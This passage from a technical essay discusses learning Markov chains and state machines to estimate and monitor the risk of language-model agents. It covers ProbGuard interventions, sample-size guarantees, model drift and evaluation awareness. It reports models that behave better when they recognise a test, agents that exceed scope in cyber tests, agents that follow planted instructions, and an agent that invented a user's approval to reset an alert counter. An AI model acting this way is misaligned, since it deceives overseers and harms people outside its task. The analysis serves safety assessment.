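| Identification | 9 | 0.300 | 10/33 = 0.303 | 0.28 |
| Improper payment | 0 | 0 | 1/33 = 0.030 | 0.02 |
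| **Risk over the whole run** | | **0%** | **1/11 = 9.1%** | **6.7%** |

The smoothed risk is fairly close to the truth, but only by luck. An agent that never pays improperly could easily produce the same 30 observations, and the assessor would again calculate 9.1%. The result also depends on the size of the imaginary count. Adding 0.1 instead of 1 to each outcome gives a risk of 1.1%, and adding 5 gives 26%.

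An interval describes this uncertainty better than a single number. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* treats the imaginary counts as a prior belief and updates it with the real counts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 31% for the refund agent's risk. The lower end is above zero only because of the imaginary payment. The upper end is close to the 28% that the zero-failures bound gives for nine clean conversations.

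With more data, the imaginary counts matter less. If the assessor saw 3,000 requests in the same proportions and still no improper payment, the smoothed risk would be 1/902, or 0.11%. For small samples, smoothing is mainly useful because it stops a model checker from assigning zero probability to an unobserved hazard.

### ProbGuard: intervening before a violation

The risk monitor ProbGuard uses a smoothed chain to predict violations while an agent is running. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor works as follows:

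1. An expert writes the safety rule, and the program takes its predicates from it. Here they are "stove on", "agent in the kitchen" and "time limit reached". Each possible combination of answers is a state.
2. The program records runs of the agent and counts the moves between states. In the example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, which gives a raw frequency of 16.85%. The program then adds one to every move that the expert considers possible. A crashed car, for instance, can't go on to reach its destination, so that move keeps a probability of zero.
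3. A model checker calculates, for each state, the probability that the agent will never break the rule from then on.
4. During a live run, the monitor looks up this probability at every step and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ. A higher threshold therefore makes the monitor stricter.

The monitor can intervene by stopping the agent or by adding a warning to its prompt. The warning contains the rule, the current state and the predicted violation with its probability. The language model then chooses its action again, but may ignore the warning. Calculating the probability from scratch took 430 milliseconds per decision, but the chain doesn't change during a run, so the program can calculate and store the probabilities in advance. Looking them up took less than 50 milliseconds for chains with up to 32 states.

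Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on household tasks in a simulated home, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's language model. They learned each task's chain from 30 runs:

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
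| Warn and continue | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented 94% of the unsafe runs, but also 82% of the completed tasks. A monitor that stopped runs at random would reduce both by the same proportion. The chain clearly does better than that, but at this threshold most of the reduction in unsafe runs comes from stopping the agent so often that it rarely completes a task.

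Warnings gave a much better trade-off, preventing 65% of the unsafe runs while reducing completed tasks by 20%. It is unclear how much of this depends on the chain, because the results don't include an agent that simply received the safety rule in every prompt. The warning also changes the agent's context, so a chain learned from unmonitored runs may not describe what the agent does next.

### False alarms in the driving tests

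Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tried ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. Apollo doesn't use a language model, so these tests show that the monitor works with other kinds of system but add little evidence about language model agents.

The monitor raised an alarm before every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. The threshold made a great difference to the false alarms on safe drives:

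| Threshold θ | False alarms on safe drives | Warning times before violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds |

At the threshold that gave the longest warning, the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so that warning is uninformative. At the threshold with no false alarms, one warning came 0.01 seconds before the car broke a red-light rule, too late for any intervention.

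The predicted probabilities also look more precise than they are. In a left-turn scenario, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report a collision risk of 47.15% in one state and 56.78% in another, and describe such figures as well calibrated. But they learned the chain from 30 runs. If an assessor found collisions in about half of 30 runs, the 95% margin of error on that rate would be about 18 percentage points.

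### How many runs the guarantees require

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate how many runs they would need for a formal guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the chain's probabilities are within ten percentage points of the true ones. They would need 185 to 1,016 runs for the single property that the monitor checks. The lower figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality for estimating any one probability, ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.1²), rounded up. With 30 runs, the same formula guarantees an error of at most 25 percentage points.

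The paper acknowledges that 30 runs are too few for the guarantee and says the aim was to test whether the monitor is useful with little data. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would be loose for safety purposes, because an error of ten percentage points would allow a true risk of 6.7% to appear as zero. Reducing the permitted error to one percentage point would take about 18,400 runs by Hoeffding's inequality.

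A stronger, uniform guarantee covers every property the assessor can state in CTL, a formal language for describing possible futures. In the household tests it would require 530 to 100,000 runs, because the runs must visit every state enough times. The required number of visits increases with the square of a conditioning number, which measures how much small errors in single steps can grow over a run. This number ranged from 1 to 481 for the household chains and from 10 million to 100 million for the driving chains.

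The driving chains are so sensitive because the car's abstract state rarely changes. Suppose a car has one chance in a million of crashing at each step and one in a million of arriving safely, and otherwise stays in the same state. Its eventual risk of crashing is 50%. If the assessor's estimate of the per-step crash probability is off by one in a million, the calculated risk is either zero or 67%. A language model agent that spends hundreds of steps in a state such as "editing files" could cause the same problem.

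For driving, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore give up the uniform guarantee and use raw frequencies. The problem with the 30 clean requests then returns, because the estimated probability of any move that never occurred in the recorded runs is zero.

Learning a chain also generally takes more observations when some of its states are rarely visited, as the states just before a hazard often are. In *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) study chains that keep returning to all their states, observed in one long run. They prove that the number of observations needed must depend on how often the chain visits its rarest state and on the chain's spectral gap, which reflects how quickly the effect of the starting state fades.

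### What more runs cannot correct

All these guarantees compare the learned chain with a true chain that has the same states. They limit the error from having too few runs, but assume that the states are right. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees don't cover a poor choice of predicates, which can make the agent's future depend on more than its current state.

A learned chain can understate the risk, as it does for the agent that pays only on repeated requests. If the assessor uses one state for all unidentified requests, the chain gives a risk of 31.8% after any request, however many runs it is learned from. That is correct after a customer's first request, but the true risk after a repeated request is 45.5%. Suppose a monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below 60%. After a repeated request, the true probability is 54.5%, so the monitor should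 intervene, but the learned chain gives 68.2%, so the monitor does not. The estimate is wrong, again, because the merged states are not lumpable.

ProbGuard makes such errors likely because it uses only the predicates that appear in the safety rule. The rule about the stove mentions the stove, the kitchen and the time limit, but in the example by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, the robot leaves the kitchen because someone has asked it to fetch a parcel. No predicate records such requests, so the monitor would predict the same risk whether or not one is pending.

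### Testing whether the chain fits

An assessor can at least test a learned chain against the recorded runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a program that accepts a chain only if it passes two tests.

The timing test compares how many steps successful runs took with how many the chain predicts. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The order test checks whether the next step depends on the last two states or only on the last one, by comparing a second-order chain with the ordinary first-order chain. The second-order chain always fits the recorded runs at least as well, so the test uses the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes each additional parameter.

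In a control experiment, the developers generated 30 sets of runs from a first-order chain and 15 from a second-order chain. The timing test and the order test both accepted all 30 first-order sets. The timing test also accepted all 15 second-order sets, but the order test rejected every one. A chain can therefore predict accurately when an agent will finish and still be wrong about the path it takes. The timing test is also weak for safety purposes because it ignores the timing of failed runs.

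The order test can also miss a dangerous dependence if it is rare. With five transient states, success and failure, a second-order chain has about 120 more parameters than a first-order one. The test rejects the first-order chain only if the second-order chain raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by more than 120. In the earlier example of logs with 1,000 calm requests and 40 repeated ones, eight of which led to an improper payment, treating the two kinds of request separately raises the log-likelihood by only about 27. Chance fluctuations would add about 60 on average, for a total of about 87, so the test would usually accept the first-order chain, which merges the two kinds.

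The program did well in its main evaluation, which used only synthetic runs. The developers built seven Markov chains modelled on published summaries of agent frameworks and generated 400 runs from each. They fitted a chain to half of each set of runs and compared it with the other half. At every number of steps up to 50, the predicted share of successful runs was within 5.3 percentage points of the observed share, and all seven chains passed the timing test.

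Markov chains generated these runs, so the evaluation shows that the program can recover a chain when there is one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states that this doesn't prove real agents behave like Markov chains, and leaves tests on real benchmark runs to future work.

### When runs share a hidden cause

An assessor may also want to know the risk over many conversations. Benchmarks report two similar quantities for an agent that succeeds with probability R in a single run. The first, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k runs, and the second, written passᵏ, is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent, then

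pass@k = 1 − (1 − R)ᵏ and passᵏ = Rᵏ.

These formulas can be wrong if the runs share a hidden condition, such as a prompt template, a cache or the difficulty of the task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that the true pass@k is then no higher than its formula gives, and the true passᵏ is no lower. For k of at least two, the formulas are exact only if the hidden condition does not affect the probability of success.

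The same mathematics applies to hazards. If conversations are independent, the random refund agent has a 50% probability of improperly paying at least one of ten unidentified customers, and a probability of less than one in 500 billion of paying all ten. If an agent's identity service instead fails on one day in 15, and the agent pays every unidentified customer on those days and none on the others, the average risk is still 6.7%. But the agent would then pay either all or none of ten unidentified customers on the same day, so the probability of at least one improper payment and the probability of ten are both 6.7%.

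Such a condition also makes clean tests much less informative. If the assessor runs 100 conversations on one day, the agent with the unreliable identity service has a 93% chance of passing them all. If the conversations were independent and had the same average risk, that chance would be only 0.1%. The zero-failures bound also requires independence, so 100 clean runs on a single day don't justify its limit of about 3%.

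*Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests detecting a shared condition by comparing Rᵏ with the observed share of groups in which all k runs succeed. If the observed share is much larger, the runs are not independent. This works only if the condition varies across the tests, so the assessor should run them on several days, under different server loads and with different versions of the prompt.

### Learning a chain or counting failures

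Instead of learning a chain, an assessor can run the agent many times and count how often it reaches the unsafe outcome. This method, called statistical model checking, does not require the assessor to define states or assume the Markov property.

The two methods often give the same overall risk. If every recorded run ends in an absorbing state and the chain uses raw frequencies, the chain's risk equals the share of runs that reached the hazard. This holds even if the states are badly chosen, which is why the merged chain above gave the right overall risk of 31.8%.

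A learned chain can help when few runs are directly relevant to a question. Suppose an assessor has logs of 100 unidentified customers of the random refund agent and wants to know the risk for someone the agent has already refused five times. Only about 17 customers will have asked a sixth time, and there is a 31% chance that none of them received an improper payment. The chain can use all of the roughly 330 requests to estimate the risk, because the number of earlier refusals doesn't affect this agent's behavior. If the agent became more likely to pay with each refusal, the chain would underestimate the risk, and counting improper payments among the 17 would be a better guide.

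In experiments with the simulated slot machine, the chains that Mao and colleagues learned gave good estimates for rare events that direct counting missed, but also gave small probabilities to impossible events. Overall, neither method was clearly more accurate. With a million recorded symbols, direct counting had an average error of 0.012, excluding two properties for which its error was infinite. That is more than twice the error of the learned model with 133 states, but about the same as that of the model with 80 states, so merging too many states removed the learned model's advantage.

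The measure of error also favoured the learned models. Mao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if a method assigns zero probability to a possible event but finite if it assigns a small probability to an impossible one. They defend this choice by arguing that the first mistake is usually more dangerous. An assessor looking for hazards would probably agree, but someone who has to investigate every predicted hazard might not.

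In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) compared learning with direct counting on several protocols and other simulated systems, giving each method the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. Direct counting was significantly more accurate. Learning worked well for systems with few states, such as random chains with eight states, but its estimates could be far off for larger ones. In some cases the estimates also fluctuated as the amount of data grew, so an assessor couldn't tell which one to trust.

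The two studies' results probably differ partly because Mao and colleagues gave both methods the same data, while Wang, Sun and colleagues gave them the same time. A simulated protocol can produce a new run almost instantly, so direct counting can collect many more runs while the learner is still merging states. Runs of a language model agent are slow and expensive, and merging states takes little time by comparison. The equal-data comparison is therefore more relevant to agents.

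Learning a chain also has two practical advantages. First, a single model can answer many questions. Mao and colleagues needed a few seconds to check 61 properties on a learned model and several hours on the raw data, although they describe their direct checking method as very inefficient. Second, a chain can estimate what happens after the recorded runs end. If the assessor's tests stop after three requests, direct counting gives the random refund agent a risk of 4.4%, while a chain learned from the same tests can recover the full 6.7%. This extrapolation depends on the assumption that the agent treats a fourth request like the first three.

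When a system can't be restarted often enough to count failures, its risk has to be computed from a learned model. Wang, Sun and colleagues learned models of a water-treatment plant from one long recording, and these predicted each next reading of three sensors with an average probability of at least 0.97. An agent that works for weeks on a single project would also be hard to restart often enough.

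Neither method finds events that are too rare to appear in the runs. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that their learned chains gave a probability of zero for a file-transfer protocol with very small failure probabilities, and they note that direct counting is ineffective there too. Smoothing would have replaced the zero with a number that depended mostly on the imaginary counts. For such events, an assessor has to direct the tests at the hazard or use near misses, as Jones and colleagues do in their forecasting method.

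## Differences between the tested agent and the agent in use

A risk calculated from a learned machine applies to the agent, tools and customers that produced the runs. Each transition in the machine depends on the language model, the harness, the environment and the inputs together, so the machine has no separate part for each. If any of them changes after learning, the machine may no longer be accurate.

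### What changes after learning

Different changes damage different parts of the machine. For the refund agent, they could look like this:

| Change | Example | What becomes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | The agent pays 6% of unidentified requests instead of 2% | Probabilities, sometimes transitions |
| The developer edits the prompt or tools | A new tool issues store credit | The alphabet has no symbol for store credit |
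| Memory accumulates | A saved note calls the customer trustworthy | The start state no longer fits every new conversation |
| Users adapt | Customers share a wording that works | Probabilities |
| Tool results contain hostile text | An order record tells the agent to skip the identity check | A transition from look-up to payment is missing |
| Other agents send messages | A delivery company's agent requests a refund | Symbols and transitions are missing |

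A new tool is easy to notice because the state machine has no symbol for its name. Changed probabilities are much harder to notice, especially when the provider updates a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

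Even a dated model name may not guarantee stable behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on how an evaluating model shapes an agent's preferences, using the same dated version of GPT-4o. The measured effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that an unannounced update to the model is the only plausible explanation. An undetected fault in the experiment could also explain the zeros, but either way the May results did not hold in June.

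Announced upgrades also change behaviour. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual comparison of Claude versions, one version wrote JavaScript instead of Python and another wrapped its output in extra data. Such changes could break a program that translates outputs into symbols. Upgrades aren't always safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests in agent tests among the models compared. An upgrade may leave the state machine's graph unchanged and alter only how often the agent takes each path, since one machine could replay the runs of four different models.

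Editing an agent's prompt can affect its behaviour as much as changing the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in simulated workplaces, adding a policy on when to ask for the user's approval reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 38.0% to 7.4%. In simulated hacking exercises by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

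Memory is harder to test, because a learner normally resets the agent before each query, while an agent in use may keep notes for months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, says that its automated audit has limited coverage of very long runs and that users may need many turns to talk a model into a harmful action.

A decision process doesn't fix how often each input occurs, so it can avoid errors like the nine-fold one when customers change their mix of calm and repeated requests. But it doesn't help if customers find a new wording that the agent is more likely to accept and that is still coded as r in the alphabet.

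Attackers can also hide instructions in the web pages and documents that an agent reads. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing company Gray Swan used a different set of 1,810 attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. An assessor who learns a state machine using only harmless tool results will find none of the transitions that these attacks cause.

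Messages from other agents pose a similar problem. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board that contained instructions to act improperly, such as disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. The developers repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so the 52% doesn't indicate how often it happens in ordinary use. If a harness records messages from other agents as user messages, the learner will also merge them with customers' requests.

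### How often models recognise a test

An agent may behave differently in tests than in use even if nobody has changed it, for example because it can recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether someone would use the output or score it. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The twelve models had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89, and for each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model did best.

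Some of this success may come from differences between the two sets of transcripts. Only 24% of the test transcripts involved an agent using tools, compared with 44% of the real ones. A model that labelled every transcript with tool use as real and the rest as tests would reach an AUROC of about 0.60. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so the results show whether models can recognise a test when prompted, not how often they consider the question on their own. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers using internal activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

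The evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in six environments designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated, without being asked, in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the lower setting. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment.

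A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activations into text, and a second model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The second model judged that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that the figure does not show how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

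### How behaviour changes

The clearest recent measurement comes from a small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The task offered an improper shortcut, and in some runs the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
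| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment. The line may also work partly as a reminder to behave well, which isn't the same as a model noticing a test by itself.

Other evidence suggests smaller effects. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested. This modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on other evaluations, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise reported that awareness of being tested had risen significantly but had so far changed behaviour only modestly. It is therefore well established that models recognise tests, but the effect varies too much between models and tasks for an assessor to correct a learned machine by a standard amount.

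Awareness of being tested does not always make an agent look safer. In some audit transcripts of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found signs that the model considered the environment fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. If such a belief is wrong, the action can have real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations. OpenAI's system card notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted out of scope.

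### Why learning by queries is exposed

An active learner's inputs rarely resemble ordinary conversations. To fill its table for the refund agent, L* might send the same sentence four times in a row, or keep supplying identification to an agent that has already accepted it. Simulated customers also have no real product problem to describe and don't make small talk.

If every query starts a new conversation and the harness keeps no memory, the agent can't see that thousands of other queries are nearly identical. The repetition still matters because the same translator writes every message, so a clue that reveals one conversation to be a test probably does the same in most of the others. Anthropic reasoned similarly about three sets of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The suite consisted of many similar variants and the model often said that it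 was being tested, so the company expected it to be aware of the testing throughout and chose not to report full results.

Suppose the refund agent pays 2% of unidentified requests in conversations it treats as real, and none in those it recognises as tests. If it has an 80% chance of recognising each of the learner's conversations, independently of the others, it will pay only 0.4% of these requests during testing. The chance of seeing at least one payment in 228 repeats then falls from 99% to 60%. If the agent recognises the translator's style every time, no number of repeats will reveal the payment.

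Recognising a test then works like a trigger for good behaviour. Unlike the rare triggers discussed earlier, this one is present in nearly every test and absent in ordinary use. The alphabet has no symbol for it, and it is also present in the tests that replace equivalence queries, so a machine that describes only the agent's behaviour under test will pass them.

### Learning from real conversations

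The most direct remedy is to learn the state machine from logs of ordinary use. This largely removes the problem of test recognition, because the customers and the money are real. But an assessor who has to approve a new agent before release doesn't have such logs yet, and logs of the previous version describe only that version. For an agent already in use, the assessor can combine logs with queries for sequences that no customer has tried. Monitoring after release can help with the remaining differences, though recent system cards report that models can sometimes avoid detection when testers instruct them to.

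An assessor can also place queries inside realistic tasks. OpenAI did something similar with 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. It removed the last turn of each conversation, had the new model produce that turn instead, and used another model to simulate the tool results. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

When a judge model was shown pairs of runs and asked which was real, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI then excluded all tasks in which either Astra or Sol had voiced such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so voiced awareness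 doesn't explain the difference, though unvoiced awareness still could.

This method is hard to use with L*, which needs answers to particular input sequences, because customers determine how real conversations begin. It works better for learners that estimate probabilities from samples, or for checking whether two histories belong to the same state. For that check, the assessor could take 500 real conversations for each history, add the same refund request to all of them and compare how often the agent pays.

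The recorded beginnings should also come from the same family of models as the agent. Li and colleagues found that models rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, whichever model did the rating. The difference remained even when the tested model rewrote as many as nine of the most recent messages. A conversation that begins in another model's style may therefore not pass as the agent's own.

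### Relearning after a change

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict rule for announced model updates: the company suspends the agent, discards the old description of its normal behaviour and builds a new one before the agent returns to work. The rule is meant for a monitor that tracks an agent's reasoning, but an assessor could also apply it to a learned machine. By the earlier estimates, relearning a small decision process would take roughly half a day in a simulated environment that finishes one conversation per second. An assessor could do that for a new model every few months, but not for a prompt that developers edit several times a day.

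Adaptive learning reduces the work of learning a new state machine by reusing an old one. The learner begins with the sequences that reached and separated the old states, and checks whether they still do so. For the deterministic refund agent, it would try r and rr immediately, without waiting for the counterexample rrr. Carlos Damasceno and colleagues studied this approach for evolving software in 2019, and *Adaptive Behavioral Model Learning for Software Product Lines* (2022) applies it to families of related programs. Adaptive learning saves less work with a random agent, because the learner still has to estimate the new probabilities from new runs.

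None of this helps if the assessor doesn't know that a change has happened. A simple safeguard is to send the agent a fixed set of requests at regular intervals. *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift between versions t and t + 1 as

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where x is a request and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses, such as answering or refusing. For a random agent, D is above zero even without an update. If the refund agent pays 2% of unidentified requests, two runs of the same request differ with probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%. If an update raises the payment rate to 6%, D rises only to 7.8%.

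The assessor therefore has to measure how often the unchanged agent disagrees with itself. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this when they compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. *RADE* also warns that D misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. For example, if the agent starts sending refunds to the wrong account, every outcome is still "pay".

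Small changes in an agent's behavior take many more runs to detect than large ones. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after updates, opens with an imagined support agent whose accuracy falls from 93% to 71% after a silent update. Detecting such a fall with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level, would take about 45 runs of each version. Detecting a rise in the rate of improper payments from 2% to 6% would take about 370 runs of each version, and from 2% to 3% about 3,800.

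Some drift detectors monitor conversations instead of sending test requests. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) scores each user prompt to a coding agent by its similarity to a small set of reference texts, and adds a warning to the agent's context if the prompt suggests a deviation. Because the score depends on the prompt, it wouldn't change if an updated agent began to pay a request that it used to refuse.

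### Comparing two machines

A fixed set of requests can reveal only changes that affect the agent's responses to those requests. If the assessor learns a state machine from each version of the agent, a program can search for any sequence of requests on which the two machines differ. Engineers at Philips found faults this way when they replaced their old control program.

*A Multi-level Methodology for Behavioral Comparison of Software-Intensive Systems* (2022) describes two kinds of comparison, one of which, language comparison, checks whether two state machines allow the same sequences. For deterministic machines with outputs, a program can run the two side by side and return the shortest input sequence that produces different outputs. If the old refund agent paid an unidentified customer on the third request and the new one always refuses, that sequence is three requests in a row (rrr).

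The LTSDiff algorithm compares the structure of the machines, which don't have to be deterministic. It matches the most obviously equivalent states first, uses them to match neighbouring states, and rejects matches that conflict. It then produces one combined machine, with states and transitions marked to show what the versions share and where they differ.

With agents, both comparisons can miss changes and report false ones. Two versions can allow the same sequences but make improper payments at very different rates, so the assessor has to compare probabilities too. Two machines learned from the same agent may also differ because of chance or the order in which the algorithm merged states. Learning two machines from the old version shows how large such differences are, and replaying a suspicious sequence on both versions shows whether the change is real.

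Comparing versions can also mislead if they react differently to tests. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 46 percentage points less often than Fable 5.1 when the prompt identified the task as a benchmark, but only 23 points less often when it didn't. An assessor who compared state machines learned from obvious tests could have overestimated the improvement by a factor of two.

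### An invented reply

The alphabet can fail to cover behaviour that nobody expected. During Anthropic's internal use of Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, someone had asked an agent to count consecutive alerts that no human had responded to. The agent made up a user's name, claimed that this user had told it "well done Claude!", and reset the counter. Anthropic lists this among a few "somewhat harmless but erratic" behaviours.

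Suppose an assessor had already learned a machine for this agent, with the symbols "alert", "human reply", "increase counter" and "reset counter". The alphabet would probably have had no symbol for inventing a reply. The machine could still have exposed the error, depending on how the symbol "human reply" is recorded. If the harness records it only when a message from a person arrives, the run contains a reset straight after an alert. A machine learned from normal runs would lack that transition, so a monitor could raise an alarm. If a language model labels the steps from the agent's account, it might record the invented message as a human reply, and the run would look normal.

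Discovering the missing symbol through more testing would take a very large number of runs. Anthropic saw this whole group of behaviours in fewer than 0.001% of completions. Even at a rate of 0.001%, an assessor would need about 300,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and would still have to notice that the reply was invented.

The refund agent could make the same mistake by falsely claiming that a customer had supplied identification. An assessor can prepare for this without predicting its exact form, by letting only the identity-check tool produce the symbol "identified" and recording the agent's own claims under a separate symbol. The assessor could then see when a payment followed only a claim.
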